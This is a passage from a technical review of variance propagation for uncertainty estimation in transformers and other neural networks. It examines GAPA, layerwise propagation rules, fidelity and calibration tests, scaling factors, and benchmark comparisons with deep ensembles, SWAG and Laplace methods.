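For classification, Bergna and colleagues instead use a formula that divides each mean score by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of that score, and then applies the softmax. This can give misleading results when the variances differ. Suppose class A has a mean score of 4 with variance 10, and class B has a score of exactly 3. Averaging over random draws gives A a probability of about 0.6. The formula reduces A's score to 1.8 and leaves B's at 3, so A's probability is only 0.23. The formula can therefore change the predicted class, even though GAPA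 leaves the mean scores unchanged.

For their language model, Bergna and colleagues keep the 512 highest-scoring tokens at each position and sample 512 sets of scores.

### Other ways to represent uncertainty in attention

Several papers from 2026 take different approaches. *UAT-LITE* (2026) uses Monte Carlo dropout, so each run can produce a different attention pattern. It then divides the variance of the prediction between layers with the law of total variance,

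Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X]).

If X is the state of one layer and Y is the prediction, the first term is the variance that later layers add, and the second is the variance already present at that layer. Repeating this at each layer shows where uncertainty builds up. The paper describes these contributions as approximate diagnostic signals, not as evidence that a particular layer caused the uncertainty. The method requires running the network many times.

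*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) builds uncertainty into attention by treating it as a Gaussian process prediction, which has a variance as well as a mean. Attention weights measure how similar a query is to each key, much as a kernel measures similarity in a Gaussian process. The method approximates the kernel with random features, so its compute grows linearly with the number of tokens rather than quadratically. For simplicity, the paper describes attention with equal query and key weights. Pretrained language models normally have separate ones, so applying the method to them may not be straightforward.

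*Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) starts from a pretrained transformer and the same link with Gaussian processes. It rewrites the stack of layers as a series of Gaussian steps, then trains a single model to reproduce all of them. This carries uncertainty through the whole stack, and the paper reports good results on vision and language tasks. The method requires training a new component, whereas the rules above apply to the existing layers.

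### What has been tested

The three main methods have been tried on different models and with different sources of variance.

| Method | Transformers | Where variance enters | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ViT-Base, GPT-2 | Last two blocks of ViT, last four of GPT-2 | Classifying images and short texts |
| Wieczorek and colleagues | Two ViTs, ViLT and BEiT-3, with 1.8 to 228 million weights | Weights throughout the network | Classifying images, answering questions about images |
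| Bergna and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-3B, with about 3 billion weights | Activation functions in chosen blocks | Telling two sources of text apart |

The number of blocks the variance passes through matters more here than the size of the model. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the variance passed through at most four blocks. They used GPT-2 to classify text instead of generating it, by adding a layer that read the last token's vector. Each task, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, had only two possible answers.

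Bergna and colleagues used the largest model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, but in one of their main experiments they placed GAPA at layer 27. The model has 28 blocks, so if the numbering starts at zero, this is the last one. The activation functions in a block come after its attention layer, so the variance would not have passed through attention. Earlier layers generally worked less well, possibly because later layers separate the two sources better, or because the variance becomes less accurate as it passes through more blocks.

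The tests by Wieczorek and colleagues are therefore the best evidence for propagation through a whole transformer. Their larger models have 12 blocks and process images, alone or with text. However, Wieczorek and colleagues correct the variances with fitted factors, so good results do not show that the uncorrected rules are accurate at that depth.

None of these experiments involved generating text. The LLaMA test used existing 96-token passages and averaged the uncertainty over all positions. Wieczorek and colleagues leave generation to future work.

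*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) separates propagation through the layers of a model from propagation across the steps of generating an answer. The rules in this section address only the first. In generation, the model chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs again. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.55 and "Lyon" 0.45, and chooses "Paris", the next step receives "Paris" as an exact input, with no variance to reflect how close the choice was. The stored values from earlier tokens can still carry variance, but the model could confidently describe the wrong city.

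Errors at different steps are correlated, as in the networks of Adams and Venturi, but those networks output continuous numbers. A method for text would also have to account for the tokens the model could have chosen but did not.

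## Checking and calibrating the propagated variance

The transformer rules use many approximations, and an error in one layer can distort the variances in every later one. Developers therefore need a fidelity test, which compares the propagated variances with those from Monte Carlo sampling, and a usefulness test, which measures how well the variances help predict which answers are wrong.

### Finding the layer where the variances go wrong

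A fidelity test has four steps.

1. Draw M sets of weights from the posterior, or M noisy copies of the input if the variance enters there.
2. Run the ordinary network on each draw and record the value of every unit.
3. Compute each unit's mean and variance over the M runs.
4. Run variance propagation once, compare the means, and divide each propagated variance by the sampled one.

The ratio should stay close to 1 at every layer. If its typical value over five blocks is 1.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the third block introduces an error and the later ones pass it on. If the values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, every block loses some variance.

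The developer can find the cause of the error by testing the suspect layer alone. The first step is to give the layer's rule the sampled means and variances of its inputs. If the result matches the sampled output, the rule works and the error came from earlier layers. If it doesn't, the developer runs the real layer on new inputs drawn from independent Gaussians with the same means and variances, which satisfy the rule's assumptions. If the rule's result matches this new output, the real inputs are correlated or far from Gaussian. Otherwise, the formula itself is inaccurate.

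The sampled variances are noisy too. With 200 samples, each has a typical error of 10%, and in a layer of 768 units the worst ratio will be off by about 30% by chance alone. An average over units is reliable enough to locate a faulty layer, but a developer should repeat the sampling before concluding that a single unit is faulty.

Averaging over inputs can hide large errors. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) compares Wu and colleagues' propagation method with sampling on a small network trained on a standard energy dataset. With 128 units in the uncertain layer, the total variation distance between the two predictions averaged 0.017 but reached 0.064 at the worst test input, where the two methods' probabilities for some outcome differ by 6.4 percentage points. People who use uncertainty estimates care most about unusual inputs, so a fidelity test should report the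 worst cases along with the average.

### A test of the normalisation rule

Wieczorek and colleagues tested their LayerNorm rule, which uses the expected denominator, in isolation. For synthetic inputs, they drew the means from a standard Gaussian and the variances uniformly between 0 and 5, and used 4,000 samples as the reference. For real activations, they recorded the propagated means and variances entering each LayerNorm in trained transformers, and drew 200 samples from each of those distributions. In both tests, their rule matched sampling more closely than the frozen denominator did.

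As the previous section noted, the frozen rule's variances are about 3.5 times as large as theirs on the synthetic inputs, but the main text of their paper states that the rule underestimates the variance. A caption in the appendix correctly states that the rule overestimates the variance. It adds that the rule also overestimates the size of the means and that the error grows with the input variance.

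The test on real activations shows only that the formula is accurate when its assumptions hold. Each sample treats the units as independent Gaussians with the propagated means and variances, so the test cannot detect correlations between units or errors from earlier layers. The full test, with sampled weights, is needed to check whether the assumptions hold twelve blocks into a transformer. Li and colleagues leave to future work the related task of estimating their method's approximation error to identify where it fails.

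### Good predictions from inaccurate variances

Even an accurately propagated variance can be useless if the weight posterior is wrong, because propagation reproduces the posterior's mistakes. Kuang and Lin warn that the propagated distributions can also be inaccurate when the predictions are good, and give a toy example. A model multiplies a standard Gaussian by a learned weight a, so its output has variance a². Suppose the propagation formula wrongly gives 2a. If the data have variance 9, training settles on a = 4.5, where the formula matches the data exactly, but sampling from the same model would give a variance of about 20.

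Results from Li and colleagues also show that one of the two properties can hold without the other. They fine-tuned ViT on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with an IVON posterior. Propagation scored 0.083 on negative log-likelihood (lower is better), compared with 0.134 for averaging 50 sampled networks. If propagation only reproduced the sampling result, the two scores should be closer. Part of the advantage probably comes from a scaling factor that they fitted to validation labels, which can compensate for a poor posterior.

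### Measuring usefulness

Testing usefulness requires labelled data not used in training or calibration. Suppose a model answers five yes-or-no questions, listed here from its most to its least confident answer. Coverage is the share of questions answered if the model stops at that row, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
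| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | Wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 0.70 | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

**Negative log-likelihood** is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The first question contributes −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05. The third contributes −ln 0.20 ≈ 1.61, because the model gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.20. The average is 0.61, slightly better than the 0.69 a model would get by always answering 50%.

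For a numerical prediction with mean μ and variance v, the same measure is ½ ln(2πv) + (y − μ)²/(2v), where y is the true value. If the prediction is off by 2, the measure is 2.9 for v = 1, 2.1 for v = 4 and 3.2 for v = 100. The measure is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so it penalises variances that are either too large or too small.

**Expected calibration error** groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. The three answers with confidence above 0.75 have an average confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.67, a gap of 0.22. The other two have a gap of 0.15. The calibration error is therefore 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 0.15 ≈ 0.19.

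**The risk-coverage curve** plots the last two columns of the table against each other. The area under it, 0.197 here, is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage. With the same two mistakes, the area could range from 0.13 for the best ordering, with the mistakes last, to 0.71 for the worst, with the mistakes first.

**Coverage at risk** is the largest coverage that keeps the risk within a limit. In the example, it is 80% when the limit is 25% and 40% when the limit is 0.5%.

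A model can be well calibrated without being able to rank its answers by reliability. If it gives every answer a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't help anyone choose which questions to skip. Li and colleagues' GPT-2 results come close to this on WiC, a task that involves deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Their method was right 50.0% of the time, which is chance level, yet had a calibration error of only 0.024. A rival method that linearises the whole network at once was right 63.0% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.117. The negative log-likelihoods were almost equal, at 0.694 and 0.695, and both are about what a model would get by always giving each answer a probability of 50%.

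A variance should also be compared with an alternative that takes little compute, because the mean network's confidence already predicts many errors. Wieczorek and colleagues use temperature scaling as one baseline. It divides the mean network's scores by a single fitted constant and ignores the variances. They fitted it on the same calibration data as their own method, so extra labels do not explain the difference between the two methods.

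### Scaling factors

Wieczorek and colleagues correct the propagated variances by multiplying every variance at a selected layer by a learned factor. They found that the factors worked best just before activation functions and normalisation layers, where their propagation rules let the variance change the means. They fit the factors by freezing the rest of the network and minimising the negative log-likelihood in ten passes over a validation set. Li and colleagues apply a single factor at the output and choose it by grid search.

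A factor applied to a whole layer can correct a general tendency to lose or gain variance, but not errors that differ between units, as in the earlier example of two ReLU units whose sum and difference need opposite corrections.

The factors are also fitted to labels, not to sampled variances. If a posterior's variances are half as large as they should be, the fit may double the propagated variances even where propagation was exact. This could improve predictions but make the variances less faithful to the posterior, so a scaled variance inside the network no longer estimates the variance that sampling from the posterior would give.

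Some fitted values are extreme. For the model BEiT-3, the factor on the final scores was above 100 on the visual-reasoning task NLVR2 and below 0.1 on the question-answering task VQAv2. The posterior may be part of the reason. IVON's setting λ was 200 times as large for NLVR2 as for VQAv2, which would make the weight variances smaller if the curvatures were equal, though they probably weren't. On VQAv2, a factor below 0.1 removes over 90% of the final variance, so much of the method's benefit there may come from the way earlier variances shift the means rather than from the variance that reaches the output.

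### What each component contributes

Wieczorek and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time and averaged the results over six benchmarks. Lower values are better in every column except accuracy and coverage, and the area and calibration error are multiplied by 100.

| Version | Accuracy | Area under curve | Coverage at 0.5% risk | Coverage at 1% risk | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
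| Full method | 78.8% | 6.20 | 19.1% | 28.7% | 2.19 |
| Frozen LayerNorm denominator | 78.6% | 6.34 | 16.3% | 26.0% | 2.06 |
| Delta method for activations | 78.6% | 6.29 | 17.4% | 28.2% | 3.52 |
| One factor, at the output | 78.3% | 6.48 | 16.6% | 26.4% | 2.24 |
| No factors | 78.4% | 6.46 | 17.2% | 27.3% | 4.06 |
| Li and colleagues | 78.4% | 6.39 | 15.4% | 25.7% | 2.83 |
| The same, with a factor per layer | 78.4% | 6.35 | 15.6% | 26.8% | 2.87 |
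| The same, with no factors | 78.4% | 6.39 | 14.9% | 25.9% | 5.24 |

The standard errors for coverage are between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, so differences of less than about one point mean little. The normalisation rule matters most for coverage at 0.5% risk, which falls by 2.8 points without it. Yet the frozen denominator gives a slightly lower calibration error, another case where better calibration does not come with better ranking.

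The benefit of giving each layer its own factor, instead of using one at the output, depends on the propagation rules. Separate factors raise coverage at 0.5% risk by 2.5 points under Wieczorek and colleagues' rules, in which the variances shift the means, but by only 0.2 points under Li and colleagues' simpler rules, in which they do not. Without separate factors, accuracy under Wieczorek and colleagues' rules is no higher than under the simpler ones.

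### Whether one factor can improve abstention

Multiplying every output variance by the same number leaves the inputs in the same order of variance. Wieczorek and colleagues argue that such a factor therefore cannot help a model decide when to abstain. But a system normally abstains when its final confidence is low, and confidence depends on the mean as well as the variance, so the factor can change which inputs it abstains on.

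In a classifier with two classes, the confidence is approximately the sigmoid of m/√(1 + πv/8), where m and v are the mean and variance of the margin between the two scores.

| Input | Mean margin | Variance | Confidence | Confidence with a factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Input A has the larger variance in both cases, but the factor changes which input the model would skip first. When the factor is near zero, the model ranks inputs by their margins alone, as the mean network does. When the factor is very large, the model ranks them by the margin divided by the margin's standard deviation.

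Even temperature scaling can change the order of predictions by confidence when there are more than two classes, because confidence also depends on how the scores of the other classes are spread. After temperature scaling, coverage at 0.5% risk stayed at 8.5% on NLVR2, which has two possible answers, but rose from 7.1% to 10.2% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Coverage at 1% risk on ImageNet hardly changed.

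Li and colleagues' results support the argument's conclusion better than its logic does. Under their rules, adding the output factor changed average coverage from 14.9% to 15.4% at 0.5% risk and from 25.9% to 25.7% at 1% risk, and both changes could be due to chance. But they chose the factor to improve the likelihood, and one chosen to rank errors correctly might do better.

### Signs of failure

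Variances that explode or vanish with depth are the easiest problem to notice. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026), which propagates variance through generative models, notes that the variance grows multiplicatively from layer to layer. A modest bias in each layer therefore becomes a large one. If each of 12 layers multiplies the variance by 1.5, the total grows 130-fold, and if each multiplies it by 0.7, only 1.4% remains. Some growth may be real, so the propagated variances should be compared with the sampled ones. LayerNorm can also hide an explosion, because dividing by the expected denominator turns a huge input variance into output means close to zero rather than a huge output variance.

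A scaling factor far from 1 is another warning. A factor of 100 means that the uncorrected variance was badly wrong for its purpose. The cause could be the propagation rules, the posterior or a likelihood that barely depends on the factor. Refitting the factor on different halves of the validation data would show whether it is stable, and a fidelity test would distinguish a problem with the propagation rules from one with the posterior.

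A sharp change in accuracy is also worth investigating. On MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences are paraphrases, Li and colleagues' method had an accuracy of only 41.6%, compared with 72.0% for the method that linearises the whole network. Both methods keep the mean network's scores, so the variances, or the formula that combines them with the scores, must have changed many answers.

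Calibration can also fail when the data change. Developers fit the factors on validation data that resemble the training data, and a factor that suits sharp photos may be far too small for blurred ones. They can check for this directly by measuring calibration error, without refitting, on labelled data with a known change, such as rotated or blurred images. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on rotated handwritten digits, and their method was less overconfident than the alternatives.

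They also gave photos of house numbers to a ViT trained on CIFAR-10, which has no class for them. The model spread its probability more evenly over the classes for these photos than for familiar ones, and the two groups were clearly separated. This is evidence that the variances respond to unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot test calibration, because every answer about a house number is wrong. Wieczorek and colleagues leave detecting out-of-distribution inputs to future work, so we don't know whether their per-layer factors, some of them extreme, still help on such inputs.

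## How it compares with ensembles and other Bayesian approximations

An ensemble supplies a range of plausible networks, whereas variance propagation must be given a distribution to work from. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, similarly distinguish the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarises it. If an ensemble beats variance propagation, the propagation rules may be inaccurate, or the input distribution may be too narrow. Only an experiment that holds either the rules or the distribution fixed can show which.

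### How the rivals work

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. The ensemble's answer is the average of its members' predictions, and the disagreement between those predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) notes that training compute, storage and test time all grow roughly in proportion to the number of members.

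Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout stays on at test time, so each pass switches off a different random set of units, and the spread of the outputs over many passes measures the uncertainty. A network already trained with dropout needs no further training, but each sample requires another pass. The method of Postels and colleagues calculates the same spread in one pass, so it is more a faster version of Monte Carlo dropout than a competing method.

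SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) builds a weight posterior from the path that training takes. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes how SWAG continues training from a finished solution at a constant learning rate and records the weights along the way. If one weight takes the values 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, its mean is 1.0 and its variance is 0.02. SWAG also records which weights moved together over the last few steps, and averages this low-rank covariance with the diagonal variances to get its covariance matrix. It can therefore represent some of the trade-off between the "rim" and "handle" weights that a purely diagonal posterior loses. Prediction normally requires sampling weights from the resulting Gaussian and running one pass per sample.

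The globally linearised Laplace method starts from a Laplace posterior with mean w* and covariance Σ, and replaces the whole network by its tangent in the weights:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*).

J(x) contains the slope of each output with respect to each weight, so the outputs have covariance J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ. If the weights in different layers are independent, the chain rule makes this almost identical to layerwise propagation with the delta method, provided that the layerwise version keeps every covariance between units. The only difference is the small term that multiplies weight variance by input variance. Global linearisation includes the covariances between units automatically, but it needs a separate gradient calculation for each output. Reading the variance of all 768 units in one transformer layer would take 768 gradient calculations for each token.

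Last-layer methods treat only the final weights as uncertain. If φ is the vector of activations entering that layer and Σ is the covariance of the weights for a class, that class's score has variance φᵀΣφ, which takes almost no time to compute. Distance-based methods measure how far an input's activations are from those of the training data. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) estimates the density of training activations around those of a new input. SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process) constrains the layers to keep the activations of different inputs apart, then replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. GAPA belongs partly to this family, because it computes variance from distances and then propagates it.

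### What an ensemble adds

Suppose a model with a single weight w predicts w²x₁ + wx₂, and every training example has x₂ = 0 and a target equal to x₁. Then w = 1 and w = −1 fit the data equally well. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, the model predicts 3 if w = 1 and −3 if w = −1.

A Gaussian centred on w = 1 with variance 0.01 gives a prediction of 3 with variance 0.09. Propagation is exact here, but the predicted variance is far too small. An ensemble with half its members at each of the two solutions gives a variance of 9. Small ensembles can also fail to show the disagreement. If five members each reach one of the two solutions with equal probability, all five will reach the same one 1 time in 16.

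Large networks also have many separate regions of low loss, called basins. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) compared the predictions of networks from different random starts with those of networks found along one training path. The different starts led to different kinds of solution, while networks from a single path made similar predictions even when their weights were quite different. A SWAG or Laplace posterior describes one basin, so neither sampling from it nor propagating its variance can recover how predictions differ between basins.

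How much uncertainty an ensemble captures depends on how its members differ. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) cites evidence that, after an early point in training, copies of a network that continue with different data orders usually reach solutions connected by a straight path of low loss. An ensemble made by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times may therefore stay in a single basin. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses an ensemble baseline whose three members differ in their data order. If they also shared their starting weights, the baseline would be a poor substitute for a full ensemble.

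The two approaches can be combined. If member m of an ensemble predicts μₘ with propagated variance vₘ, the total variance is the average of the vₘ plus the variance of the μₘ. In the one-weight example, that is 0.09 + 9 = 9.09. MultiSWAG does the equivalent by sampling from a SWAG posterior around each member. The benefit of the extra variance is uncertain. Sørensen and colleagues cite work in which adding local posteriors to an ensemble improved performance on out-of-distribution data but reduced it on familiar data.

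### Three ways to use the same posterior

Li and colleagues come closest to testing the propagation rules separately from the posterior. In each experiment they fixed a weight posterior, then made predictions by sampling, global linearisation or layerwise propagation. For ViT, they placed a diagonal posterior on the attention layers of the last two blocks and used 50 samples. The table gives the results for a Laplace posterior on five sets of images, where lower values are better.

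| Images | Log-likelihood loss: sampling | Linearised | Propagated | Calibration error: sampling | Linearised | Propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.099 | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.499 | 0.426 | 0.114 | 0.081 | 0.017 |
| Textures | 1.361 | 1.297 | 0.981 | 0.308 | 0.275 | 0.041 |
| Satellite images | 0.390 | 0.325 | 0.297 | 0.113 | 0.042 | 0.013 |
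| ImageNet-R | 1.262 | 1.210 | 1.192 | 0.133 | 0.103 | 0.089 |

Propagation, sampling and global linearisation had nearly the same accuracy. Propagation had the best likelihood and calibration on every dataset, but Li and colleagues fitted a scaling factor to labelled validation data only for propagation, their own method. In the ablation by Wieczorek and colleagues, removing such a factor from the same method almost doubled its calibration error. A fair test would also fit a factor for sampling and global linearisation.

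Matching the sampled result is not always desirable either. When Li and colleagues moved the Laplace posterior to the MLP layers, sampling had a calibration error of 0.432 on the satellite images, compared with 0.139 for global linearisation. The usual curvature formulas for a Laplace posterior are exact for the linearised network, so sampling from that posterior can produce weights with which the real network performs badly.

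Li and colleagues also compared their method with last-layer Laplace and concluded that treating more layers as uncertain helps. On ImageNet-R, the log-likelihood loss fell from 1.83 to 1.19. But they fine-tuned only the layers they treated as uncertain, and accuracy also rose from 63.9% to 72.5%, so much of the gain could have come from fine-tuning more layers.

Propagation's speed advantage is clearer. On an Nvidia H100, one image took 3.7 milliseconds in the ordinary ViT, 4.4 with propagation, 17.2 with global linearisation and 191 with 50 Laplace samples. Sampling took about as long as 50 complete passes. Since only the last two of the 12 blocks have uncertain weights, a more efficient program would run the first ten once and repeat only the last two. That would take about 34 milliseconds, and propagation would still be almost eight times faster. Keeping covariances between the entries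 of each value vector raised propagation's time to 14.7 milliseconds and left the results almost unchanged.

### Mixed results on GPT-2

The GPT-2 experiments used a diagonal Laplace posterior on the MLP layers of the last four blocks. Li and colleagues' results do not support their claim that their method "systematically outperforms sampling".

| Task | Measure | Sampling | Linearised | Propagated |
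|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Accuracy | 60.6% | 67.8% | 62.2% |
| | Log-likelihood loss | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.665 |
| | Calibration error | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.027 |
| WiC (word meanings) | Accuracy | 51.1% | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| | Log-likelihood loss | 0.716 | 0.695 | 0.694 |
| | Calibration error | 0.097 | 0.117 | 0.024 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | Accuracy | 66.5% | 72.0% | 41.6% |
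| | Log-likelihood loss | 0.658 | 0.609 | 0.706 |
| | Calibration error | 0.080 | 0.111 | 0.109 |

Propagation had a worse likelihood than sampling on two of the three tasks. On MRPC it was also less accurate and less well calibrated, and its likelihood was worse than if it had always assigned each answer 50%. Always choosing the more common answer would give an accuracy of about 62% on BoolQ, 50% on WiC and 66% on MRPC. Neither sampling nor propagation clearly beat these accuracies on any task, whereas global linearisation did on all three.

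All three methods used the same kind of posterior, so global linearisation's success shows that the posterior was usable. On BoolQ and WiC, propagation may have failed for the same reason as sampling, but that cannot explain its result on MRPC, where it was 25 points less accurate than sampling. On this evidence, global linearisation is the better choice for classifying text with GPT-2, despite the computation it requires.

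### Propagation against ensembles and dropout

Li and colleagues did not test ensembles or dropout. Schmitt and Roth did in 2021, though their tests are now mainly of historical interest. They compared their propagation method with an ensemble on seven small regression datasets. Their method gave the test data a higher likelihood on three and a lower one on four, and four of the seven differences were smaller than the ensemble's standard deviation. On CIFAR-100, the method had a lower error rate than Monte Carlo dropout with eight samples (25.3% compared with 27.9%) and was better calibrated, but dropout was better calibrated on CIFAR-10. One pass took about six times as long as a pass through the ordinary network, so the method was only moderately faster than eight dropout samples.

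The more recent comparison, by Bergna and colleagues, tests GAPA's distance-based variances and the propagation rules together, so it cannot show which of them is responsible for the results.

Their regression tests cover flight delays (Airline), song release years (Year) and taxi journeys (Taxi). They report the log-likelihood loss and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the average absolute error to predictions with a spread. Lower is better for both. VaLLA is a variational version of linearised Laplace.

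| Method | Log-likelihood loss: Airline | Year | Taxi | CRPS: Airline | Year | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.121 | 3.673 | 3.775 | 18.70 | 5.02 | 3.76 |
| Dropout | 5.102 | 3.689 | 3.849 | 19.07 | 5.13 | 4.59 |
| Ensemble | 5.053 | 3.639 | 3.631 | 18.21 | 4.83 | 3.38 |
| VaLLA | 4.965 | 3.485 | 3.232 | 18.79 | 4.97 | 3.98 |
| GAPA | 4.946 | 3.470 | 3.112 | 18.07 | 4.66 | 4.04 |

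GAPA has the best likelihood on all three datasets, but on Taxi its CRPS is worse than that of every other method tested except dropout. The paper's text names ELLA, a Laplace variant, as the best on Taxi, but the ensemble has a lower (better) CRPS. GAPA's central predictions are identical to the ordinary network's, so only its spreads can have raised the CRPS. Very wide spreads would explain the pattern, since they limit how much a few huge errors reduce the likelihood but make typical predictions too vague.

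The likelihoods also depend on more than GAPA. For regression, Bergna and colleagues added a small network, trained on labels, that predicts the noise in each target, and their results don't isolate its contribution. On a measure of calibration where lower is better, the ensemble and dropout score between 0.93 and 0.96, while the ordinary network scores between 0.13 and 0.21. This is hard to reconcile with the ensemble's better likelihood, and the evaluation may have treated the ensemble and dropout differently from the other methods.

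The next tests measured how well each method detects unfamiliar images. Bergna and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (FMNIST) and used the other dataset as the unfamiliar one. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. An uninformative score gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The first score in the comparison is the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. The second, mutual information, subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions and so measures only their disagreement. If two predictions for a pair of classes are 90–10 and 10–90, their average is 50–50, so the entropy is 0.69, and the mutual information is 0.37. If both predictions are 50–50, the entropy is the same but the mutual information is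 zero.

| Method | Trained on digits: entropy | Mutual information | Trained on clothing: entropy | Mutual information | Test time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.846 | 0.821 | 1.2 |
| Dropout | 0.923 | 0.944 | 0.850 | 0.911 | 4.3 |
| Ensemble | 0.936 | 0.962 | 0.863 | 0.938 | 11.9 |
| Laplace with KFAC | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.909 | 0.970 | 2.8 |
| DDU | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.876 | 0.983 | 8.2 |
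| GAPA, diagonal | 0.963 | 0.976 | 0.941 | 0.993 | 2.1 |
| GAPA, full | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 8.9 |

GAPA detected unfamiliar images better than the ensemble in every comparison and took much less time. The ensemble had better likelihood on familiar images, with a loss of 0.373 on clothing compared with 0.390 for diagonal GAPA. On digits, GAPA's loss was 0.073, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.068.

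An appendix that should repeat these results with standard deviations gives different numbers. It lists the ensemble's loss on clothing as 0.473 and GAPA's loss on digits as 0.109, even though the reported standard deviations are below 0.001. The ensemble's two clothing detection scores in the appendix are also identical to DDU's in the main results, which suggests a copying error. GAPA beats the ensemble at detection in both versions, but small differences between methods deserve little weight.

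### Larger image networks

Bergna and colleagues then used four pretrained ResNets of increasing depth on CIFAR-10, with photos of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. These are the results for the deepest, ResNet-56.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Log-likelihood loss | Test time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.924 | 0.252 | 0.9 |
| Mean-field variational posterior | 0.929 | 0.188 | 1.2 |
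| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.229 | 3.0 |
| Laplace with KFAC | 0.917 | 0.193 | 4.1 |
| VaLLA | 0.960 | 0.188 | 364 |
| GAPA | 0.953 | 0.230 | 3.3 |

VaLLA was best at detection on three of the four networks, and GAPA was best on the fourth, ResNet-44, by 0.931 to 0.928. GAPA was about 100 times faster. Most of the Laplace variants beat GAPA on likelihood, which is consistent with GAPA giving little variance to familiar-looking images that the network misclassifies.

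The choice of layer also affects the balance between detection and likelihood. In a separate test on clothing, moving GAPA from the third layer to the fourth raised the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.973 but increased the log-likelihood loss from 0.309 to 0.353. A developer might therefore choose one layer to catch ordinary mistakes and another to catch unfamiliar inputs.

The ResNet comparison omits ensembles, dropout and DDU, and the paper reports no results for SWAG. The evidence that GAPA beats ensembles therefore comes only from small networks and simple images. Bergna and colleagues also don't report how well the distances detect unfamiliar images before any propagation, so we don't know whether propagating the variance to the output works better than reading it at the chosen layer.

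### Distribution shift and language models

The case for ensembles is strongest when test data differ from training data. Ovadia and colleagues benchmarked methods under such shifts in 2019. According to Sørensen and colleagues, accuracy and uncertainty estimates both got worse as the shift grew, and deep ensembles were generally among the most robust methods.

Sørensen and colleagues tested nine methods on naturally occurring shifts in data. They trained two kinds of network to identify sleep stages in brain recordings from healthy mice, then tested them on recordings from narcoleptic mice, rats and other laboratories. Methods that combined several basins (deep ensembles, MultiSWAG and a similar method without local posteriors) did best. Averaging over networks usually improved accuracy and calibration on the shifted data but helped only modestly on familiar data. It did not help predict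 where two human scorers would disagree, perhaps because that disagreement reflects ambiguous recordings more than uncertainty about the weights.

None of the nine methods uses variance propagation, but the single-basin methods include last-layer Laplace and a mean-field posterior, which are common starting points for variance propagation. Propagating such posteriors more accurately would not make them cover the other basins.

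Ensembles can still be poorly calibrated under severe shift. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested a ResNet-18 on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout were both right about 58% of the time. The ensemble's calibration error was 0.206, lower than dropout's 0.251 but far too high to trust its confidence. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) also found that BatchEnsemble, which uses less memory because its members share most of their weights, gave better uncertainty estimates than a deep ensemble on a shifted version of Adult, a table of census records.

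There is less evidence on language models. *UAT-LITE*, which uses dropout to adjust attention, reduced the average calibration error of BERT text classifiers from 0.107 to 0.096 on three tasks. Plain temperature scaling did better on data similar to the training data, but it was not always best for deciding when to abstain under stronger distribution shifts.

Bergna and colleagues compared GAPA with temperature scaling on LLaMA-3.2-3B, on the task of telling Wikipedia passages from other web text. Temperature scaling had the advantage of a temperature chosen to work best on the test passages, but GAPA still beat it once GAPA had about 1,000 stored activation vectors. GAPA's variances therefore contained information that no single rescaling of the scores could provide. The only other baseline was last-layer Laplace, which did no better than chance because its curvature estimates were close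 to zero. The experiment did not test whether GAPA can find false statements, which is much harder to score than telling two sources of text apart.

### Costs and evidence side by side

In the table below, a pass means one run of the ordinary network.

| Method | Training cost | Test cost | Variance of hidden units | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | One full training run per member | One pass per member | Not directly, because units in different members do not correspond | Strong, including under distribution shift |
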